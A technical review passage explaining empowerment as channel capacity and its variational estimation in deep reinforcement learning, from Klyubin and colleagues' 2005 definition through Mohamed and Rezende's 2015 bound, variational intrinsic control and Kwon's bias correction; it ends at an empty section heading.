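# Variational Empowerment and Skill Discovery in Deep Reinforcement Learning

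## Control measured as information: the ideas needed

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its surroundings, in the units of information theory. It is high when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and tell them apart afterwards, and zero when every action leads to the same outcome. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as something an animal or a robot might pursue when it has no more specific goal. For years researchers used it mostly in small artificial worlds, because computing it requires going through everything the agent could do. Since 2015 researchers in deep reinforcement learning have trained neural networks to estimate a lower bound on empowerment, which is what "variational" refers to here. They have also trained agents to learn sets of distinct behaviours, or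 skills, by maximising closely related quantities.

### An agent without a task

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

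In reinforcement learning, a person usually writes the reward for one particular task. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe two problems with this. If rewards are rare, the agent seldom finds one and has little to learn from. What it does learn is also hard to reuse, so a robot rewarded for reaching one door may be no better at reaching the next. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that some environments offer no external reward at all. Intrinsic motivation is the general term for methods in which the agent instead computes a reward from its own experience, without reference to a task.

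In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a rule of thumb that agents should, other things being equal, keep their options open. The idea came partly from board games such as Othello, where a player with more available moves is generally better off, whatever the plan. Counting the available actions doesn't quite measure an agent's options, because two actions may have the same effect and one action may have different effects on different occasions. Information theory has tools for both problems.

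### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain one is about X before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. The entropy of k equally likely outcomes is log k, the maximum for k outcomes. Entropy uses a logarithm so that independent uncertainties add. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a group of relays, where one more relay doubles the number of possible states and so adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number.

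Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has seen Y. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent. The two ways of writing it always agree, so Y carries exactly as much information about X as X does about Y. This symmetry is convenient in statistics, but it means that mutual information alone can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

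The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if an outcome possible under p has probability zero under q. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. If p is a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads three times in four, D(p ‖ q) is about 0.21 bits and D(q ‖ p) about 0.19. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution p(x, y) and the product p(x)p(y), which is the distribution X and Y would have if they were independent. The lower bound of 2015 holds because a divergence is never negative.

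### The 2005 definition

Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as a message to its own future. In communication theory a channel is a table of probabilities p(y | x): for each signal x that the sender puts in, how likely each signal y is to come out. How much information gets through depends on the table and also on how often the sender uses each signal. Maximising over the sender's habits leaves a property of the channel alone, its capacity:

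C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

For an agent, the input is a sequence A of n actions, the output is the state S′ in which it finds itself n steps later, and the dynamics of the environment supply the table. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel from a given starting state s:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The 2005 definition uses the agent's sensor reading instead of S′, so effects the agent can't perceive don't count. The two definitions are the same when the agent observes the full state. The number n is the horizon. The action sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and observes only at the end. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) report an example in which reacting along the way raises empowerment, though most calculations up to then had left out such feedback.

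This mutual information equals H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s). The first term grows with the variety of states the agent might end up in. The second term subtracts the part of that variety that the agent's actions do not determine. If no action affects the outcome, the state has zero empowerment, however many outcomes are possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats this combination of variety and controllability as common to many formal accounts of intrinsic motivation.

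In a deterministic world the second term is zero, because the action sequence determines the result. This leaves the entropy of S′, which is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment therefore equals log k, where k is the number of states reachable in n steps. For an agent on an unbounded grid that can step in four directions or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues counted 2n² + 2n + 1 reachable cells. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, although there are 3,125 different five-step sequences.

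An option that leads to the same outcome as another doesn't increase empowerment. Suppose an agent has three options, a, b and c, and that a and b both lead to a red room while c leads to a blue one. If the agent picks evenly, the entropy of its choice is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Someone who sees only the room can't tell a from b, so the mutual information between option and room is only the entropy of the room, which is red two times in three. That is about 0.92 bits. If the agent instead picks a, b and c with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, the rooms become equally likely and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. This is the maximum for two rooms, so the empowerment is 1 bit, with or without b.

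Maximising over the action distribution matters more when many actions lead to the same state. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing uniformly among the actions gives about 0.05 nats of mutual information between action and resulting state, while the capacity is log 2, or 0.69 nats. They also describe a three-state world with a trap. From one of the states the agent has two distinct options, but most longer action sequences end in the trap. As the horizon grows from one step to five, the information from uniform choice falls from the equivalent of 2 distinguishable outcomes to 1.14, while the capacity stays at 2.

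Empowerment concerns what the agent could do, so the distribution that attains the maximum is used to measure a state, and the agent need never act on it. To use empowerment as a motive, one computes E(s) for nearby states and has the agent move to the one with the highest value.

Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver them to another. With no reward and a horizon of three steps, empowerment was higher at the centre of the grid than in the corners. It was also high at the passenger's location and, once the passenger was aboard, at the destination, which are the subgoals of the delivery task. This match is partly due to the test's design, since a delivery sends the taxi back to the centre and so gives the agent one more outcome to choose from. It is not guaranteed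 in other tasks. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment.

### What the computation demands

In a noisy world, channel capacity can't be found just by counting reachable states. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto published in 1972 and Blahut (1972) presented independently in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*. It takes the channel's table of probabilities and computes the capacity, along with an input distribution that attains it.

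It starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences. For each sequence a, it computes the divergence between the outcomes of that sequence and the outcomes of the current mixture of all sequences:

d(a) = D( p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s) )

It then multiplies the probability of each sequence by exp(d(a)), rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until they settle. This shifts probability from sequences whose results many others duplicate to sequences with distinctive results. The average of d(a) is the running estimate of the capacity.

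In the two-room example, one round is enough. When a, b and c are picked with equal probability, the red room has probability ⅔, so the multiplier is 1.5 for a and b and 3 for c. Multiplying the initial probabilities of ⅓ by these values gives ½, ½ and 1, which rescale to ¼, ¼ and ½. Every multiplier is now 2, so further rounds change nothing, and the estimate is log 2, or 1 bit.

The length of the list of action sequences limits this method. With m actions and a horizon of n there are mⁿ sequences, so each extra step multiplies the list by m. The version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states pairs every sequence with every other in each round, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions and ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences and about 95 trillion pairs, although on the open grid those sequences lead to only 221 cells. Mohamed and Rezende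 gave this exponential growth as a reason for turning to neural networks.

A short horizon takes less computation but misses much of what empowerment is meant to measure. One-step empowerment in a maze depends only on the walls right beside the agent, so an agent shut in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues observe that in a ten-by-ten maze, 100 steps are enough to reach any cell from any other, so empowerment is log 100 everywhere. It then gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

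The algorithm also needs the table of p(s′ | s, a) for every action sequence a before its first round. Either someone already knows these probabilities, or the agent has to learn a model of the dynamics, as it does in some of the experiments by Jung and colleagues.

### Causes and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. An intervention sets one variable from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

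For example, a robot might open an umbrella whenever it sees clouds, in a place where half of all days are cloudy and it rains on every cloudy day and no other. The causal graph has arrows from clouds to umbrella and from clouds to rain, but none between umbrella and rain. In a record of the robot's days, the open umbrella and rain always occur together, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If a coin toss decides whether the robot opens the umbrella, it rains as often with the umbrella open as with it shut, and the mutual information is 0. The capacity of the channel from umbrella to rain is also 0, because opening the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, however the robot chooses when to open it.

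Empowerment uses the probability of an outcome when the action is set independently, as by a coin toss. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information is symmetric and therefore acausal, whereas capacity requires complete control over the input. Salge and colleagues adopt computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation by intervention, in which the channel has to describe what follows from setting the action. One may estimate the channel from recorded behaviour only after ruling out any influence of the outcome on the action and any common cause, such as weather that affects both.

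Every empowerment value therefore depends on causal facts, but those facts may not be recoverable from the value. In one of their 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on their grid. When the agent had a sensor for the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. Without that sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as on a grid with no box, even though the agent's actions still affected the box.

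That experiment started with known dynamics. The neural methods that followed mostly don't. The agent acts, a network learns to infer from the results what the agent did, and any knowledge of how the world works has to be acquired during training. The psychologist Alison Gopnik conjectured in 2024 that control and causal knowledge reinforce each other. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), summarizes the conjecture as saying that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily becomes more empowered, and that an agent that becomes more empowered ends up with a more accurate causal model, if only an implicit one. The first half is fairly easy to believe, since knowing what a lever does helps an agent use it. It is much less obvious that an agent trained to control its world thereby learns how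 that world works.

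## 2015: A trainable lower bound on empowerment

In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende, at Google DeepMind, replaced the enumeration of action sequences with neural networks that learn from the agent's own experience. One network takes the agent's starting and final states and predicts which actions it took in between. Another proposes action sequences and is trained to favour those that the first can identify from their results. If the agent can act in many different ways from a state and the predictions are still accurate, it has a lot of control there. The method needs no table of transition probabilities, and the states can be raw images. However, it estimates a lower bound on empowerment, not the exact value, and the gap between them depends on how well the predicting network has learned.

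### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information has two equivalent forms, and here the choice between them matters. Writing it as H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) requires the probability of each outcome, which an agent without a model of the world doesn't have. The other form is

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy, because the agent knows how it picks its own actions. Mohamed and Rezende call the distribution it picks from the source, ω(a | s). The second term is harder:

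H(A | S′, s) = −E[log p(a | s′, s)]

E is an average over actions drawn from the source and their outcomes. The true posterior p(a | s′, s) is the probability that the agent took actions a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. Computing it takes Bayes' rule, which again requires the unknown dynamics.

In 2003 Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, had found a way around this problem for noisy communication channels. They put a distribution q of their own choosing in place of the posterior. Since log p equals log q plus log (p/q), the information splits into three parts:

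I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)] + E[log (p(a | s′, s) / q(a | s′, s))]

For any one outcome s′, the last part averages log (p/q) over the actions that could have led there, with the posterior as weights. That is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Averaged over outcomes, it is

E over s′ of D( p(· | s′, s) ‖ q(· | s′, s) )

A divergence is never negative, so dropping this part can only lower the total:

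I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, and q is the decoder. The gap is the expected divergence that the last step dropped (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017, *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*). It closes only when the decoder matches the posterior for every outcome that occurs. Even then, the bound can underestimate empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all sources and the source used may be a poor one (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

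Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, picks each half the time, and reaches the intended side with probability 0.9. The entropy of its choice is 1 bit. Someone who finds the agent on the left should be 90% sure that it chose left, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the true information is 0.531 bits. A decoder that is only 70% sure gives

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.363 bits

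The missing 0.168 bits are the divergence between a 90:10 split and a 70:30 split. A decoder that always answers 50:50 gives zero.

Overconfidence can do more damage. A decoder that is 99.99% sure makes the same best guess as the correct one, so it is right just as often. But when the agent slips, one time in ten, this decoder gives the action the agent actually took a probability of 0.0001. The bound is then −0.329 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Barber and Agakov also got negative bounds in a few poor results, which they left out of a plot of decoders for mobile-phone signals.

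The inequality holds only on average. With the correct decoder, each success contributes log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.848 bits, and each slip contributes −2.32 bits. These average to 0.531 bits, but after a lucky run of successes an agent will overestimate its control.

The bound is convenient for reinforcement learning because the agent can estimate it just by acting. The transition probabilities determine which outcomes occur, but the agent doesn't need an explicit model of them.

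### The algorithm

Barber and Agakov maximised their bound by alternating between improving the decoder for the current channel and improving the channel for the current decoder. Their source was fixed, for instance a set of images of handwritten digits, and they were designing the channel that would carry it. An agent can change its source but not its channel, which is the environment. Mohamed and Rezende therefore alternate between improving the decoder and improving the source.

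The agent samples a sequence of K actions from the source, carries it out, and records the start state, the actions and the end state. The decoder predicts the actions one at a time from the start state, the end state and the previous action. Maximum likelihood training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the actions the agent took. This is supervised learning with the agent's own actions as labels, and it tightens the bound because the decoder appears only in the term E[log q].

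For a fixed decoder, the best source has a formula:

ω*(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s), where u(s, a) = E[ln q(a | s′, s)]

Here u(s, a) is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to sequence a, averaged over the outcomes of a. The best source gives more probability to sequences that are easier to decode. Z(s), the sum of the exponentials over all sequences, normalises the probabilities. The constant β comes from a limit on the source's entropy, and setting it to 1 removes the limit. With β = 1, substituting the best source into the bound gives ln Z(s).

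In the earlier example, an agent has three options, of which a and b lead to a red room and c leads to a blue one. If it chooses uniformly, the correct decoder assigns probability ½ to each of a and b for red, and probability 1 to c for blue. The exponentials are ½, ½ and 1, so Z is 2 and the estimate is 1 bit, the same as after one round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Mohamed and Rezende prove that, in general, their update becomes the Blahut–Arimoto update when β is 1 and the decoder is the exact posterior. The learned method therefore targets the same quantity as Blahut–Arimoto but computes it differently.

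Z(s) is still a sum over every sequence. To avoid it, Mohamed and Rezende rearrange the formula for the best source into

β u(s, a) = ln ω*(a | s) + ln Z(s)

They then train two functions to satisfy it. One, h(a | s), is a network that produces proper probabilities for action sequences and stands in for ω*. The other, ψ(s), gives a single number for each state and stands in for ln Z(s). Training minimises the squared error between the two sides:

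L = E[(β ln q(a | s′, s) − ln h(a | s) − ψ(s))²]

If the fit is perfect, ψ(s)/β is the empowerment estimate, and computing it takes one pass through a network. In the left-and-right example with the correct decoder, u is −0.325 nats for both actions and ln h is −0.693, so ψ must be 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits, which is the correct value. If the fit is imperfect, ψ may be too high in some states, even though the bound itself can't exceed the true information.

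Mohamed and Rezende's method needs far less computation per pass than Blahut–Arimoto. They estimate that Blahut–Arimoto takes on the order of N^K S² operations for N actions and S states, and S is 2^400 for black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels. The computation for their networks grows only linearly with N and K and doesn't depend on S. However, a harder environment may need many more passes before the decoder works well.

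The agent then acts greedily, taking the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment one step later. This requires a way to predict the result of each action, which the empowerment estimate doesn't provide. Mohamed and Rezende note that empowerment could also serve as a reward for a method that plans further ahead.

### What the entropy limit changes

Mohamed and Rezende limited the source's entropy because maximising the bound without a limit can fail. For example, if the actions are continuous and the source is Gaussian, its variance can grow indefinitely. Karl and colleagues attribute this problem to the lack of a model. If the agent can't calculate how changing its actions would change the outcomes, entropy is the only term of the bound that responds directly to the source, so the agent increases it. The squared-error loss partly addresses this by tying the source to the decoder.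 Karl and colleagues instead gave the agent a differentiable model of the dynamics so that it could adjust the source and decoder together.

With the limit in place, the objective becomes

(1/β) H(A | s) + E[ln q(a | s′, s)]

For an exact decoder this equals I(A; S′ | s) − (1 − 1/β) H(A | s), which is the mutual information only when β is 1. An upper limit on entropy corresponds to a β of 1 or more, and when β exceeds 1 the objective penalizes the entropy of the agent's choices. In a deterministic environment this penalty doesn't change the ranking of states, because the best source uses one action sequence per outcome and every state's value therefore shrinks by the same factor.

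When actions have noisy outcomes, a β other than 1 can change how states rank. A state with two reliable actions has an empowerment of 1 bit. Suppose another state has four actions, each of which reaches its own outcome nine times in ten and otherwise lands on one of the other three at random. Its empowerment is 1.37 bits. With β at 2, the first state scores 0.5 and the second 0.37, so the agent prefers the state with lower empowerment. A β above 1 in effect favours reliable control over a wider choice of outcomes, which may be a sensible preference, but the score is no longer channel capacity. A β below 1 rewards redundant actions. With β at ½, the agent with three options and two rooms scores 2.54 bits against a true 1 bit, so the score is no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

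### Rooms, boxes, lava and a predator

Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could compute the exact empowerment of every location with Blahut–Arimoto. Nothing moved except the agent, which could move in four directions or stay put. Their own method took 20 by 20 pixel images of the same worlds as input. The horizon was five steps, as in all their experiments. The maps of exact and estimated empowerment looked alike. Both peaked at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world of two rooms.

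For the two rooms, the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. These are inconsistent for an ordinary linear fit, where R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.90 would mean a correlation of 0.95. The 1.00 is probably the slope of the plotted line, which is 1. The line lies 0.083 nats below the exact values, as expected of a lower bound. The values range from roughly 1.5 to 3 nats, equivalent to between 4 and 20 distinguishable outcomes, so the bound agrees closely with the exact values, with some scatter between locations.

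The next experiments used worlds with movable objects, which have too many states for the exact method. An immovable box in a room lowered the estimated empowerment around it, and a box that the agent could push raised it. In the 2005 work, a pushable box had this effect only when the agent had a dedicated sensor for it. An agent that works from images can see the box without one, so its designer doesn't have to decide in advance that boxes matter.

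In a world with a locked door, the empowerment estimate was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and highest near the door afterwards. In a maze that was slowly filling with lava, the agent had nine actions, including laying a block in any of four directions, and it walled itself off in a corridor. In the last test, a physics simulation, a predator chased the agent, and both were rolling spheres. The agent controlled a continuous force and learned to keep away, because being caught sent it to a random new location, which carries no information about its earlier actions.

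### From 400 states to larger worlds

Not all of the paper's reviewers were persuaded. In the reviews that NeurIPS published with it, one summed up the experiments as "we tried it on some toy problems and it seemed to work ok". Mohamed and Rezende replied that they had compared their method with the exact solution, which was the established test. They were right, and the comparison is important because it shows that the bound, the decoder and the squared-error shortcut can together recover true empowerment from pixels. An error in the derivation would very likely have shown up in this comparison.

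The result is much weaker evidence about larger worlds. An agent can visit each of 400 locations many times, so its decoder gets plenty of training in every state where it is tested. In a large world, most states are rare or entirely new. A low estimate there may mean that the agent has little control, or only that the decoder hasn't yet learned to infer actions from the resulting states, and the estimate alone can't distinguish the two. An agent that seeks high estimates could therefore avoid places simply because they are unfamiliar.

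The length of the action sequence raises a similar doubt. Another reviewer expected the approximation to get steadily worse as sequences grew longer, and Mohamed and Rezende replied that they wanted to investigate the horizon further. Five steps is a short horizon, and a decoder that sees only the previous action has trouble keeping count of earlier moves, which matters more in longer sequences. Even the exact values in the comparison were for open-loop sequences, so they understate what an agent can do when it reacts along the way.

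A good match across a whole map also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Mohamed and Rezende argue that the location of the maximum is what matters for behaviour, but a greedy agent looks only one step ahead. Its choices therefore depend on small differences between neighbouring states, and errors too small to spoil the overall match can still send it the wrong way.

Later tests support some of these doubts. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, tried the 2015 method on two simple continuous systems. For a ball in a box, it correctly found that empowerment is highest in the middle. It failed on a pendulum, where empowerment is highest in the upright position because gravity helps the agent reach many other states from there. It failed both when given the pendulum's angle and speed and when given images. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026),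 in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, also found that the method missed the high-empowerment region in simple tests. On a simulated four-legged robot, training was unstable and the robot hardly moved. Both teams were promoting their own methods, and Ji and colleagues had to rebuild the 2015 method from its published description because its code isn't public, so a better implementation might do better. Still, the size of the environment is unlikely to be the only cause of the failures, because a pendulum has only two state variables.

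Researchers still cannot check empowerment estimates against exact values in large environments. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a newer estimator for a related quantity, the information that an agent's actions carry under its current policy. It validated the estimator on five-by-five grids and on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 81 configurations, where the rank correlation with directly computed values was between 0.80 and 0.94. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) calls true empowerment intractable in continuous environments and checks its estimates by eye, looking for high values at the junctions of a maze and low ones in its dead ends, a test that estimates could pass even if they were wrong nearly everywhere.

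## 2016: Variational intrinsic control, and the bias later found in it

The agents in the 2015 method chose five actions in advance and carried them out whatever happened. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) let the agent look at the current state before each action. They replaced the action sequence with an option, a policy that also decides when to stop, and measured how many different final states an agent could reliably reach with its options.

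*Variational Intrinsic Control* tested two algorithms. The first gives each option a label, and the decoder guesses the label from the final state. It worked in small grids but failed when neural networks were added without other changes. The second has no labels, and the decoder guesses each action instead. It trained well on images, but Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that its reward leaves out part of the mutual information in environments with random transitions. Kwon's correction restores the missing part, although that part comes from chance rather than from the agent's choices.

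### Why fixed sequences underestimate control

An agent loses nothing by planning all its actions in advance if it can be certain of their results, but otherwise the plan soon stops fitting the situation. For example, Gregor and colleagues note that people get around a city quite safely, but would almost certainly have an accident if they fixed every movement before setting out.

They built a "dangerous" grid to show what this does to empowerment. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells are coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon loses track of which colour it is on. If safe moves failed one time in five, for example, a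 plan of six moves fixed in advance would avoid the corner only about a third of the time.

Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for action sequences of one to six steps. It was highest in the corridor and low in the square, where it fell further as the sequences grew longer. An agent that sought open-loop empowerment would therefore stay in the corridor. An agent that looks at its cell before moving can cross the square without falling into the trap, and their agent learned options that ended at different places inside the square. The number of reachable cells grows quadratically with the length of the option, and closed-loop empowerment is the logarithm of that number, although they write that empowerment itself grows quadratically.

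Options are also far fewer than action sequences, because only their final states distinguish them. Many action sequences end in the same state, as on the open grid described earlier.

### Options with labels

In the first algorithm, the agent starts in a state s0 and draws a label Ω from a distribution p(Ω | s0). It then follows the policy π(a | s, Ω) until it picks a special termination action, and the state it has reached is the final state sf. The decoder q(Ω | s0, sf) guesses the label. This gives the same lower bound as in 2015, with the label in place of the action sequence:

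I(Ω; sf | s0) ≥ H(Ω | s0) + E[log q(Ω | s0, sf)]

At the end of each option the agent receives the reward

r = log q(Ω | s0, sf) − log p(Ω | s0)

The average of r is the lower bound. Roughly, 1/p is the number of options the agent could have drawn, and 1/q is the number that might have led to this final state. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of groups of options that an observer could tell apart.

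Supervised learning trains the decoder to predict the label the agent drew. Reinforcement learning trains the policy so that each label leads to states from which the decoder can identify it. The label distribution shifts towards labels that earned high rewards, unless the designer keeps it fixed. The algorithm also tracks the average reward from each starting state to make training less noisy, and this average also estimates the state's empowerment.

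Gregor and colleagues first gave an agent 30 equally likely labels on a grid where a random push followed one step in five. The reward is ln 30, or 3.40 nats, when the decoder is certain of the right label, 2.71 nats when it gives that label a probability of one half, and zero when it gives all 30 labels equal probability. After training, the agent went to a different small area of the grid for each label.

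That experiment and the dangerous grid used a small set of labels and a linear function instead of a neural network. When Gregor and colleagues switched to neural networks, the algorithm failed. They suggest two reasons. The reward depends on the decoder, so it is noisy and keeps changing while the policy is learning from it. The decoder also gives low rewards in new states, which discourages exploration. They got the neural version to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the decoder with the policy fixed. With continuous labels, this worked only in some runs.

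*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) explains the instability similarly. Both the decoder and the label distribution would have to converge before the reward matched the intended objective, and neither has converged during training. Later methods kept the label distribution fixed and uniform, so only the decoder has to converge. Božić and colleagues object that the agent then no longer learns which options suit which states.

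### Options without labels

A label means nothing at the start of training. It gains a meaning as the policy learns to act differently for each label, so the decoder has to learn that meaning while it is still changing. Actions don't have this problem, because "left" has the same effect before and after training. The second algorithm therefore drops the labels and trains the decoder to infer the actions.

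Let h be the history at some step, meaning all the states and actions so far. The agent acts according to p(a | h), and after the episode the decoder q(a | h, sf) guesses each action from the history before it and the final state. The reward for the episode is

r = Σ [log q(a | h, sf) − log p(a | h)]

where the sum runs over the steps. Suppose an agent has two actions at each of two steps, picks evenly, and reaches a different room with each of the four sequences. Once it knows the final room, the decoder can name both actions with certainty. Each action then earns log₂ (1/0.5), or 1 bit, and the total of 2 bits corresponds to four rooms. If all four sequences ended in the same room, the decoder could do no better than 50:50 and the reward would be zero.

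Gregor and colleagues call these implicit options. Given a final state, the decoder is a policy for reaching it, although the agent doesn't choose a destination when it sets out. Even random behaviour ends in different places, so the decoder has useful examples from the first episode onward. The algorithm includes extra exploratory episodes that train only the decoder. Both networks are recurrent, so they carry a memory of the episode from step to step.

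On a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, the agent took 25 actions in each episode. A random agent rarely leaves its starting room, because the doors are narrow. The trained agent went straight through the doors and finished almost equally often at every place it could reach. Its average estimated empowerment was 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 states on a map of 625 cells, some of which are walls. In a three-dimensional simulation that the agent saw as 40-by-40 colour images, the estimate was 5.4 nats, or about 221 states, for episodes of 12 actions.

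On a six-by-six grid with three pushable blocks, the estimated empowerment after episodes of 15 actions was 7.1 nats, equivalent to about 1,200 states. The agent can occupy at most 36 cells, so most of the variety comes from the arrangement of the blocks. The estimate rose in stages during training as the agent learned first to reach different cells and later to move the blocks. Further experiments added moving distractors and randomly drawn images of digits, neither of which the agent could fully control.

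Gregor and colleagues also tested whether this training helps with a later task. They trained an agent this way on a 15-by-15 version of the four rooms and then placed a reward at one location. The agent learned to collect it considerably faster than one without the earlier training.

The comparison between open-loop and closed-loop options used grids where a random push followed each action. Both agents used the second algorithm, but the open-loop agent's networks received only the starting and final states. The table gives the number of distinguishable final states, estimated from the average reward.

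| Grid | Width | Actions | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the closed-loop agent could reach about ten times as many distinguishable states as the open-loop agent. Doubling the number of actions barely helped the open-loop agent, because the pushes accumulate and a fixed plan can't correct for them. The pushes still reduced the number of states the closed-loop agent could reach, from the equivalent of 403 to 46 on a grid of the same size with the same number of actions.

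### The missing terms

With 30 labels, mutual information can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, however large the world is. The version without labels has no such limit, which is one reason Kwon returned to it in 2020. Kwon asked what mutual information its reward corresponds to, and treated the option Ω as the whole trajectory, including every action and state up to sf.

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. At each step the agent picks an action a and the environment responds with a next state s′:

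p(Ω | s0) = Π p(a | h) p(s′ | h, a)

The probability of the same trajectory given that it ends in sf factorises in the same way:

p(Ω | s0, sf) = Π p(a | h, sf) p(s′ | h, a, sf)

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

I(Ω; sf | s0) = E Σ [log p(a | h, sf)/p(a | h) + log p(s′ | h, a, sf)/p(s′ | h, a)]

The reward of Gregor and colleagues consists of the terms that compare action probabilities, with the decoder in place of the exact posterior. It omits the terms that compare transition probabilities. The omission makes no difference in a deterministic environment, where each next state has probability 1 whether or not the final state is known, so the logarithms in the omitted terms are zero.

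In a random environment, the missing terms can be large. Suppose an action opens a door three times in ten, and the agent can reach a certain room only through that door. If the agent ends up in the room, the door must have opened, so p(s′ | h, a, sf) is 1 while p(s′ | h, a) is 0.3. The missing term is log₂ (1/0.3), or 1.74 bits. The original algorithm subtracts an average reward for the starting state, but this can't make up for the missing terms because their size varies between trajectories.

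Kwon calls this omission a bias, and it is one relative to the objective I(Ω; sf | s0). But Gregor and colleagues had described the reward slightly differently, as the logarithm of the number of action choices that an observer could distinguish by looking at the final state. The transition terms don't obviously belong in a reward described that way.

### Kwon's two corrections

Both corrections learn to predict the next state in two ways: from the history and action alone, and with the final state as an additional input. With m for these learned predictions, the agent's reward gains the terms

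Σ [log m(s′ | h, a, sf) − log m(s′ | h, a)]

The first correction gives every possible next state its own probability, so the designer has to know how many states there are, which is realistic only in small environments. The second handles continuous states. It adds a little Gaussian noise to each next state and fits a mixture of ten Gaussians to the result. The noise blurs both predictions in the same way, so their ratio stays nearly correct as long as the noise is small compared with the distance between states. Kwon used a standard deviation of 0.25. For states one unit apart, this makes the main factor in Kwon's error bound e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, though the bound also grows with trajectory length and the rarity of the transitions. Much smaller noise would make the ratio more accurate but training unstable.

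These corrections lose two advantages of the variational method. The agent again has to model the transition probabilities, which the 2015 bound made unnecessary. The estimate is also no longer a lower bound. Errors in the prediction that uses the final state lower the estimate, as decoder errors do, but errors in the ordinary prediction raise it because that prediction's term is subtracted. Kwon proves that the estimate approaches the true mutual information as the learned predictions approach the true probabilities.

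### Choice and chance

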